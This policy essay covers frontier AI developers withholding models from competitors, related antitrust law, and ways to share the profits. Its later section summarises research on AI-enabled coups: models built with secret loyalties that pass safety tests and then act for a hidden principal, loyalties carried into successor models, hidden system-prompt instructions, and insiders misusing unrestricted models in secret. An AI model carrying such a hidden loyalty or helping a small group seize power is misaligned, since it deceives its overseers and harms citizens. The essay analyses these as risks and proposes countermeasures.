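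Developers have enforced these rules. In the best-known case, Anthropic cut off access for Windsurf, a coding start-up whose default model was a version of Claude, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026) notes that Anthropic had a second incentive, because Windsurf competed with Claude Code. More recently, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, which SpaceX now owns, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* (2026). OpenAI's stated reason, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026), was that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service.

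| Date | Supplier | Company that lost access | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic | Windsurf | OpenAI was in talks to buy it |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | It had used Claude in testing GPT-5 |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | xAI | It was using Claude, through Cursor, to speed up its own development |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Cursor | SpaceX might not respect the terms |

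These are the best-documented examples of a developer using access against competitors. All four involved a rival AI developer or a company that such a rival owned or wanted to buy. None is a clear case of a developer cutting off an independent application company just because its product competed. Developers also apply their rules selectively. Liberty cites a report that Meta, which develops its own models, spends billions of dollars a year on Claude.

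The cut-offs concerned models that were on public sale. A company that is cut off loses the difference between that model and the next best one it can get. While several developers have similarly capable models, the loss is mainly the expense of switching. If one developer were far ahead, a cut-off under the same contract terms could put a customer out of business.

### A six-month advantage between two software firms

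Suppose firms A and B sell competing software. Each spends $1 million a month on development, and a new feature costs $1 million to build. A gets six months' exclusive use of a model that halves this cost. If A kept building one feature a month, it would save $3 million and the market would stay as it was. Instead, A keeps spending $1 million a month and builds two features a month. It releases one a month as usual and holds back the other six for a big launch at the end of month six, when B gets the model too.

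From then on, both firms can build two new features a month. The table shows what happens if B develops only its own ideas and if it copies A's features at half the cost of inventing them.

| Features built by the end of | A | B, without copying | B, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Month 9 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Month 12 | 24 | 18 | 24 |
| Month 18 | 36 | 30 | 36 |

Without copying, firm A stays six features ahead of firm B, but the lead matters less over time because A has twice as many new features as B at the launch and only 20% more a year later. With copying, B builds four features a month while A builds two, so B catches up in three months.

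Switching costs can make the effect on sales last longer than the difference in quality. Suppose 1,000 new customers enter the market each month and all choose the better product, or divide evenly if the two are equally good. In the copying case, A wins all 3,000 customers who arrive in the three months after its launch. If switching is free, half of them may move to B once it has caught up, ending A's advantage. If switching costs each customer $5,000, B has to offer a discount of that size, so winning 1,500 of them would cost it $7.5 million, or seven and a half months of its development budget.

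Switching costs also help B at first, because its existing customers are unlikely to pay $5,000 for three months of slightly better software. A's gain matters less as the market grows. Three years after B catches up, if nobody has switched, A has 54% of the customers who have joined since the launch, which is a useful advantage but not a monopoly.

The result is very different if A always gets the new model first. Suppose that a new exclusive period begins as soon as B catches up, and that each new model halves costs again. In every nine months, A shares new customers equally for six months and takes all of them for three, so it wins two-thirds of them for as long as the arrangement lasts. A single preview for selected companies is much less worrying than permanent early access, which a developer automatically has when it competes with its own customers.

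### Evidence that leads do not last

Korinek and Vipra had to revise their paper because competition increased so quickly. They wrote the first draft in September 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead and OpenAI had most of the market. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. In a popular ranking based on users' preferences, the top model had only about a 55% chance of beating the second in a direct comparison. OpenAI had cut the price of generating text by 92% in under 20 months.

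The leading firm has kept changing. Anthropic, a minor supplier in 2023, now leads in business spending on APIs, but its position is not secure either. Based on figures in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), the company's revenue rose by almost 150% between the first and second quarters of 2026, then by only 45% in the third. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on users' dislike of several Anthropic models and on the strength of Astra, so customers evidently had alternatives to Anthropic.

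Refusing to supply a competitor may fail. Brookings observed in March that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all recently made similar advances in coding, so an application company that lost one supplier could turn to another, or to a cheap Chinese open-weight model. The figures for coding tools also suggest that independent companies can grow while losing market share, at least when the market is expanding this fast.

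Falling prices give some help to companies that have to wait for access. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 10 to 13 a year. At the lower rate, the price falls by a factor of about three in six months, so a company that gets a model six months late may pay much less for it. But these estimates apply to capabilities already on sale, and the newest ones can be expensive, as the price of Mythos showed. A cheaper, older model is also of limited use to a company whose competitor has a newer one.

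The evidence suggests that no developer yet has lasting market power, even though the market has become more concentrated. But this evidence comes from a period when the leading developers sold most of their best models within months. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement. If the company is right, past changes of leader are a poor guide to what would happen once one developer achieved it and stopped selling its best models.

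### Refusal to supply and self-preferencing

US competition law generally lets a company choose its customers. Even a monopolist may usually refuse to deal with a competitor, a principle the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* in 2004. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* in 1985. A company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains had stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The Court upheld a verdict against the company, partly because it had ended a profitable arrangement without a good business reason.

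A company in Windsurf's position could try to use this exception, since Anthropic had been selling to it. But it would first have to show that the supplier had monopoly power, which is difficult while OpenAI and Google sell comparable models. A developer's refusal to sell a model it has never sold to anyone is even harder to challenge, because there is no earlier arrangement to restore. No US court appears to have ruled yet on whether an AI developer may refuse to supply a model.

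It is also hard under existing US law to challenge self-preferencing, in which a platform owner favours its own products over those of companies that depend on the platform. According to Brookings, a challenge would require a new law like the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a 2022 bill that Congress did not pass, and such a law is unlikely in the current political climate. Korinek and Vipra mention two other possibilities. US courts could apply the essential facilities doctrine, under which a monopolist must give competitors in a neighbouring market access to something they cannot do without. In the European Union, AI developers could come under the Digital Markets Act, which requires large "gatekeeper" platforms to treat business users fairly.

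Ramzanali and Rajan propose a simpler rule, modelled on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Under this rule, a developer that offers an API could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in access, speed, cost or quality, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*. Ramzanali and Rajan warn in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* that without a change in policy, developers will have a "kill switch" over applications that compete with their own. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make a similar case in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*.

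Such a rule would deal fairly well with cut-offs, and with early access given to one company over another for no good reason. It would do less about a model that a developer keeps to itself, because all outside customers are treated alike. To cover that case, the law would have to count the developer's own product team as a customer, or require the developer to sell access. Korinek and Vipra come close to the second option when they suggest ensuring that outsiders get "swift access" to the leading companies' most intelligent tools, subject to safety concerns. That exception would be hard to police, because a developer could almost always give a safety reason for refusing, and a competition regulator would need technical expertise to tell whether the reason was genuine.

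The most prominent antitrust case of 2026 is about collusion rather than exclusive access. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. AI companies later sought a broad exemption from antitrust law, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

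Under current US competition law, a developer takes little legal risk by withholding its best model on its own, even if it does so only to stay ahead. An agreement among several developers to withhold their models is riskier, because they may have to defend it in court even if its only purpose is safety.

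## Who receives the benefits of restricted systems

A company can restrict access to a model and still share what the model produces. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is public, although very few people can use the version of Claude that helped to write it. Everyone who updates Firefox gets the fixes that Mozilla made with Mythos. Conversely, an open-weight model is free to download, but most of the income from it may go to the companies that own the chips needed to run it.

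*Democratising AI* (2023) describes profit sharing as one of several things people mean by democratising the technology. Its reasons for sharing profits include easing the harm from job losses, keeping the gap between leading and lagging countries from widening, and compensating the people whose work went into the training data. A government could pursue all these aims without giving the public access to any particular model.

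Who benefits from a result depends on what the company does with it. A published proof is free to everyone, while a patented medicine reaches patients whose insurers or governments can pay. If the company finds a better way to train models and keeps it secret, the benefit goes mainly to the company, which can use the method to train its next model.

### How benefits reach people without access

Suppose a service costs $100 to provide and sells for $110, and an AI model cuts the cost to $40. If every provider can use the model, competition might push the price down to $44, which saves customers $66. If only one provider has it, that firm can charge $105, win most of the market and keep $65 on each sale. Customers then save $5 until rivals catch up. The falling price of AI models themselves fits the first case, since several companies sell similar ones. There is little evidence yet on how the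 price of a product changes when only one company can use the model behind it.

Scientific results depend less on who has the model. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through US or European regulation. Getting a model six months late therefore adds about 7% to the wait, though the delay would matter more if regulators accepted AI simulations in place of some trials, as Amodei wants. Restricting a model probably does more harm by limiting which problems it is used on, because a developer working alone picks the diseases that interest it, and specialists in a neglected disease cannot try the model on theirs. So far the best-documented public benefits of restricted models are proofs and software patches.

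Restriction can both help and hurt workers. An employer that cannot buy a model cannot use it to replace staff, so some jobs may last longer. But employees cannot use the model to improve their own work, or leave to start a business with it. Amodei mentions teams of a few people whose AI-assisted businesses bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, and such teams need good models. Workers are worst off when a developer sells products built on a private model, because they then compete with the model and cannot use it themselves.

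AI's overall effect on jobs was still hard to see in mid-2026, and the sources cited here do not separate the effects of restricted models from those of public ones. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found no evidence of widespread disruption to the labour market as of July. Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) cites US research suggesting weaker employment growth for entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations. In Guggenheim's *AI's Economic Reckoning* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu, a noted sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, said that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade.

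The profits from restricted systems go to the owners of the companies that develop them. In June 2026, Bloomberg Tax's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* put Anthropic's value at $965 billion, and Guggenheim reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI would soon be worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Since Anthropic went public in November, people who will never get access to Mythos have been able to buy shares in the company that controls it. Many already had an indirect stake in the industry, since eight technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. But people share in these profits in proportion to their savings, so those without savings receive none.

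Governments could redistribute some of this income, but AI may also weaken their tax revenue. According to Anthropic's framework, the US taxes income from work at higher effective rates than income from capital. In an invented example, workers receive 60 of an economy's total income of 100 and owners receive 40. With tax rates of 30% on work and 15% on capital, the government collects 24. If AI raises total income to 120 but workers' income falls to 36, the government collects only 23.4, even though the economy has grown by a fifth.

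Internal use delays tax revenue further, because a company that uses a model for research instead of selling it has mostly costs, which reduce its taxable profit. Investors may value the research highly and bid up the company's shares, but in most countries shareholders owe tax on the gain only when they sell.

### Inside and outside the vetted programmes

Software patches spread easily across borders, but an organisation outside a vetted programme cannot use the model on its own systems. It also has to rely on others to assess how dangerous the model is. The table shows who received or tested restricted models in 2026, and when.

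| Group | What it received |
|---|---|
| US government | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch; approved customers for GPT-5.6 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch |
| About 50 first Glasswing partners | Mythos Preview, from April |
| About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Admission to Glasswing, from June |
| About 20 organisations approved by the US government | GPT-5.6, from 26 June |
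| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra; then Mythos 5, in September |

The information about the two governments' tests of Fable comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it gave the number of countries but did not name them.

The EU gained access to the programme through negotiation. On 10 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, following what he called "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. His statement, reported in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), did not give the terms of access. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the talks lasted five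 months, so they began at about the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. When ENISA's access was confirmed, selected partners had been using Mythos 5 for three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic had promised it, Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports. The promise came around the time of the US order of 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from the model. Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* notes that both Anthropic and the US government had restricted access to the model. The order can explain the delay only until the end of June, when the Commerce Department withdrew it. When ENISA did get access, it still could not use a newer version, Mythos 5.1.

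The EU has about 450 million people and its own AI law, and still waited for months. Smaller countries presumably have less to bargain with. Amodei proposes that democracies form a coalition whose members share chips and the economic benefits of AI, coordinate approval of new medicines, and keep other countries out of the AI supply chain. Developing countries could benefit if the coalition admitted them or chose to help them. The plan would also make a country's share of the benefits depend partly on its politics. Amodei intends this as an incentive to join.

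### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for sharing AI profits across borders is a voluntary contract. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggests that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The amount depends on the company's annual profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

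| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

For a profit P in the third bracket and a gross world product G, the company owes

0.01 × (0.01G − 0.001G) + 0.20 × (P − 0.01G)

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion of profit. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

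At present very few companies would owe anything under the clause. Gross world product is now roughly $120 trillion, so the obligation starts at a profit of about $120 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported a net income of about $132 billion for 2025, so it would already owe a small amount. Anthropic's annualised revenue in November was $81 billion, so it would owe nothing even if it had no costs. A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe $800 million, or 0.4% of its profit. The clause is meant for extreme outcomes and does little about ordinary inequality.

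The low chance of a windfall is also why a company might sign. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that a developer in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit, and that the promise's expected cost at that time was about $650 million. Discounting the payments at their rate of 10% a year gives about $1 billion instead, but either amount is small for a large company. The low expected cost also helps legally, because US courts judge a corporate donation by what directors could reasonably expect when they agreed to it, just as they would judge stock options that later turn out to be worth billions. Both advantages shrink as the windfall becomes more likely, so companies have more reason to sign before anyone knows which of them will win.

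The clause covers profits from any source. A developer that sold no access to its best model but earned a large profit from medicines designed with it would owe as much as one that earned the same profit from subscriptions.

### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund holds shares or other investments for a country's citizens. Alaska set one up with oil money in 1976, and in 2023 it paid every resident $1,312, according to Fortune (2024). Several proposals in 2026 would do something similar with AI companies.

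Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious proposal, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related receipts. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion and proposes to pay out 5% a year. That is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. The fund would hold about $20,000 per person, compared with more than $390,000 per citizen in Norway's fund, according to Zuckerman (2026) in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

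The senator's office also says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. This is only partly right, because a fund that owned half the shares would bear half the losses, and a dividend set at 5% of the fund's value would also fall. A Republican Congress is unlikely to pass the bill, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

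President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, or about $175 per American. In July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). But a government stake would not automatically benefit citizens. An article in Fortune (2026) observes that income from the government's existing shareholdings has no set use, and that no programme would direct money from AI shares to people AI has harmed.

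On 6 April OpenAI published policy ideas that included a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reports that the fund would cover every citizen, including those with no money in financial markets. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

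Anthropic's June framework ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, Anthropic favours investment accounts for all Americans, which governments could partly fund with shares in AI companies. It wants to start before any crisis because the accounts need years to grow. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and support rules that slow job losses across all firms. For the most severe case, in which unemployment rises above its historical peaks, Anthropic lists a universal basic income and AI wealth funds as possibilities but is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

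Zuckerman suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want the government as a shareholder for protection against regulation and Chinese competition, and because they are struggling to make a profit. Even if he is right about their motives, the shares could still have value for the public. But his suspicion is a good reason to look closely at what a company gets in return for them.

### Taxes and guaranteed computing power

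Both companies have also raised the possibility of higher taxes on themselves or their investors. OpenAI's document proposes taxes on corporate earnings from AI and higher capital gains taxes for top earners, according to The Decoder. Amodei would finance a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains taxes. Anthropic's framework mentions a levy on AI use, measured by revenue, computing power or tokens.

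What a levy is based on matters a great deal if companies keep their best models internal. A levy on revenue would not cover a company's own use of its models. A levy on computing power would cover internal use, training and experiments, including safety research. A levy on tokens would cover internal use only if the law required companies to count the tokens their own staff and agents consume.

Guaranteed computing power would give people a resource to use instead of money. OpenAI argues that access to AI should be as basic to taking part in the economy as literacy or electricity, and calls for a "Right to AI". Tech Policy Press compares this with CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for start-ups, researchers and community groups. CalCompute was part of a 2024 California bill that OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto, though OpenAI may have objected to other parts of the bill,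 which also regulated frontier models.

A university with a free allocation of computing power would benefit from being able to run open-weight models and train small ones of its own. But it could not run Mythos without Anthropic's agreement, so a guarantee that covers only computing power would not change the gap between the models developers use internally and those available to outsiders.

### Who would make the companies pay?

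Enforcing the Windfall Clause requires someone with the standing and money to sue. If a company promised its donations to humanity in general, billions of people would each have little reason to go to court. A contract that named one charity or fund would be easier to enforce. Even so, the company in the worked example would be earning almost 2% of gross world product and could afford a very long lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting, and concede that careful drafting would not stop a company that broke its promise outright.

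A government can enforce a tax, but passing one requires a political majority. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders could challenge the constitutionality of the Sanders bill in court. A national tax also usually pays for benefits within the country, while the clause could send money abroad, which its designers consider a main advantage. Some countries would struggle to distribute the money, since only 52% of the world's people are covered by any social protection scheme, according to a figure Anthropic cites.

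Profits may also be slow to appear. Anthropic was making a loss in the third quarter of 2026, and a developer that keeps spending its income on more chips can grow enormously while owing little under a profit tax or the Windfall Clause. Taking shares avoids this problem, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect in future, but people can't spend shares. If the companies paid no dividends and the Sanders fund sold a twentieth of its shares each year to pay citizens, its 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in ten years.

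The difficulty is worse for countries without a frontier developer. When a German firm replaces some of its staff with a subscription to an American model, Germany loses income tax on the wages, and the developer books its profit in the United States or wherever it holds its intellectual property. Germany can tax sales to German customers, but a model kept in-house has no sales there.

### Income and influence

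Most of these proposals would give people money without any say in how a company uses its best model or who gets access. The Windfall Clause transfers no voting rights. Anthropic's accounts would hold shares, but the framework does not specify who would vote those shares.

The Sanders bill addresses control through a seven-member commission, which would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, so citizens would have influence only through the politicians they elect. The commission would also have a conflict of interest, because making a company delay a profitable product might reduce the payment to every American. Axios sees a similar problem with Trump's plan, since a government that owns shares has a financial reason to help AI companies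 grow.

How much this matters depends partly on whether citizens can still exert pressure in other ways, such as through their work and votes, if governments and companies come to need them less. The EU's experience with Mythos suggests that money does not make up for having no say in decisions about access. The EU could easily have afforded the model at Anthropic's prices, but it had to wait for permission from the company and, for part of that time, from the US government as well.

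Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have a right to use AI at least as capable as whatever the government uses in the case, even if that is a restricted model. A payment would be little help in this situation. The right would not cover someone in a dispute with the developer, or a foreign government that wanted to test its power grid against the newest model.

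## How exclusive access could become political power

A developer that controls access to a powerful model already has some influence over its customers and partners. The larger fear is that a small group could use such a model to take control of a government, or to keep control of one illegally. The argument has four premises:

1. Seizing power, or abusing it in office, has needed the cooperation of many people.
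2. Capable AI could replace much of their labour.
3. Exclusive access, in which one group can use a capability that nobody else has, would give that labour to a few people.
4. Secrecy would keep everyone else from responding in time.

Two works from April 2025 develop the argument most fully. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, examines how leaders of companies, armies or governments could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Stix and colleagues, mostly at the evaluator Apollo Research, focus on what could happen inside a single company. Both works are about future systems that outperform human experts at tasks such as strategy, persuasion and hacking.

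### Three risk factors for a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways AI could make coups easier. In the first, which they call "singular loyalty", a leader could replace officials or soldiers with AI systems that obey the leader alone. A human official can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system will reliably refuse one only if its developer trained it to. The leader could make the replacement openly and present it as a way to save money.

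A developer could also build a system with a secret loyalty. It would work normally for its users and pass its safety tests, but at a decisive moment it would act for somebody else. If AI systems then did most of the work of building their successors, they could build the same loyalty into them.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. If only one group had superhuman help with planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, it could build up an advantage for months before anyone saw a reason to object.

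Other ways of using AI to gain political power don't depend on withholding a model. A government could buy a publicly available model and configure it to obey one person. A model with a secret loyalty might do more harm if it were on general sale, because more institutions would rely on it. But public use can also expose crude attempts to build in a loyalty. In early 2025, users found that the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok 3, the standing text that the model reads before each request, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this, according to Stix and colleagues. Far fewer people would have had a chance to notice the instruction in an internal model.

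To reduce these risks, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to set rules against such uses, audit models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties. They advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

### Power building up inside a company

In Stix and colleagues' scenario, a company first uses its best model to speed up its own research. In their example, training methods normally become three times as efficient each year, and the model raises this to nine times. At that rate, efficiency triples every six months, so the company makes a normal year's progress in half the time. Because the gains come from better software, the company does not need to build data centres that outsiders would notice.

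The company's AI workforce might then outperform human businesses in almost any industry it entered. Regulators would struggle to keep up, and unions would have little leverage over a company with few human workers. The company could gain political power without anyone planning it, if the government came to depend on its systems for strategic work and officials got used to following the systems' advice.

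Someone could also plan to turn exclusive access into political power. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the next model. They might start with harmless uses and drift towards personal aims. Corporate wrongdoing usually involves other employees, who can object, and it leaves a paper trail. An AI system could do those employees' work with hardly anyone knowing.

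The scenario explains how a company could become extremely capable in secret, but it is less convincing about how the company would then gain political control, since even a company with superb software needs people to obey it. Stix and colleagues suggest several ways to overcome this problem, including mass persuasion and control over automated military systems. Most would work much better if the state had already handed important functions to the company's AI, so the government's purchasing decisions matter about as much as the company's secrecy.

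### How many people it takes

History supports the claim that taking power requires other people's cooperation. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers and police officers held back, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote down the decree within hours. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

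A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that a plot needs n people and that each of them has a 2% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

0.98^n

| People needed | Chance that nobody exposes the plot |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 10 | 82% |

The 2% figure is invented, and people do not decide independently. One refusal can encourage others, while a belief that the plotters have already won can make everyone give in. Some coups have succeeded with very few troops for that reason. The calculation still shows how much a plotter would gain by replacing 190 out of 200 people.

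Unlike human officials, copies of one AI model all have the same training, so 10,000 of them will probably all obey an unlawful order or all refuse it. If the model reliably refuses such orders, replacing officials with AI could make a coup harder. But this protection depends on whoever controls the training, and developers already keep "helpful-only" versions that don't refuse requests.

### Which labour AI could replace

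The AI systems of late 2026 are skilled at programming and research, but they cannot occupy a building or arrest anyone. A coup will still need armed people willing to take part, unless armies and police forces automate much more than they have so far.

Surveillance is a more immediate concern. In the 1980s the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers for a population of about 16 million. Much of their work was listening, reading and keeping files, which AI can increasingly do. A government that wanted to watch its critics this closely today would need far fewer employees, so fewer people might refuse to take part or leak information.

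AI labour is more useful for keeping power than for taking it. A head of government already has police officers, courts and tax records, and could use AI to get more out of them. Company executives who wanted to rule a country would have to acquire all of that first.

### Exclusive and secret access in practice

A lead of a few weeks or months over the public is probably too short for one group to overpower everyone else. But insiders also have far more computing power, and an employee with an unrestrained version can get help that the public version's restrictions block, even if the two are otherwise equally capable.

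The number of insiders with access also matters. Stix and colleagues distinguish between access for the whole company, for selected teams, and for a few people such as the leadership. If every employee can use a model, the public is still excluded, but thousands of people know what the model can do. Limiting access to a few executives reduces the risk of misuse by ordinary staff, but it also excludes most of the people who might notice misuse by the executives.

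Developers have not kept their models fully secret so far, as Mills's report and Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2 show. An intelligence explosion that no outsider noticed would require much better secrecy than Anthropic or OpenAI has managed. However, outsiders can know that a model exists without knowing what its most senior users ask it to do. A model's uses are easier to keep secret than its existence, and outside inspection would have to cover both.

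### Three possible holders of power

Exclusive access could belong to a company's leaders, a head of government, or an alliance of the two so close that neither checks the other.

| Holder | What they would control | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | The model's training, its unrestricted versions, and who can use it | Chips, electricity, staff, and a state that does not intervene |
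| Head of government who controls access | Licences, contracts, police and armed forces | A developer that supplies the model, and officials who obey |
| Fused company and state | All of the above | Enough people to run the data centres and security forces |

Company leaders are in the weakest position in a direct confrontation. In June 2026, for example, an export order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. A head of government has far more coercive power but normally depends on a company to build and maintain the model.

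Stix and colleagues mention that companies might merge with government projects, and expect most of their concerns to remain if that happened. The concerns could become more serious, because a merged company could no longer refuse an abusive government, and the government would have little interest in investigating the company. There were small moves in this direction in 2026, such as the talks about a government stake in OpenAI and the government's role in choosing customers, but they fall far short of a merger. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how far apart a company and the government could still be.

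### What the Pentagon and Anthropic could make each other do

Anthropic's terms barred the US military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In both uses, AI would do work that has traditionally taken large numbers of soldiers or watchers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dispute. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept a similar term, and two days later the company refused. In March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

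Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and the courts have reached opposite conclusions about them. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation". She found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order by Hegseth that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

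The majority's reasoning resembles the worry about secret loyalties, but from the state's point of view. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Whether or not the ruling was right, a military that relies on a model also relies on the company that trains it.

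On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also warned that the decision would expose US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects it to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

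So far, the government has been better at stopping Anthropic from supplying a model than at making it supply one on the government's terms. It could exclude the company from military work and, in June, get its models taken offline within hours, but it did not get Anthropic to drop the two restrictions. Anthropic could refuse, sue, and keep growing with other customers, but it could not keep a product on sale against an order or stop the Pentagon from using other suppliers.

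That last limit depends on competition. While several companies sell similar models, one company's refusal hinders the military relatively little. If only one company had a near-AGI system, its refusal would amount to a veto, and the government would have a much stronger reason to force it to cooperate.

People who trust elected governments more than companies will side with the Pentagon, since nobody voted for Anthropic's rules. But "any lawful use" protects citizens only as well as the law does. Legislators may never have banned some kinds of surveillance because that surveillance once required too many people to be practical. Until the law changes, a company's contract terms can be one of the few remaining obstacles, but they are a poor substitute for legislation because the company can change them.

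### A slower loss of influence

Citizens could also lose power without a coup. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call one way this could happen the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse. Governments that rely on oil money have less reason to educate their citizens or help them prosper, because the money does not depend on the citizens' work. If AI did most of the work, governments might rely mainly on taxes from AI companies and lose the same incentive. A democracy would have reason to worry if its reliance on these taxes began to approach Saudi Arabia's reliance on oil, which provides about 75% of the Saudi government's revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes of all kinds provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

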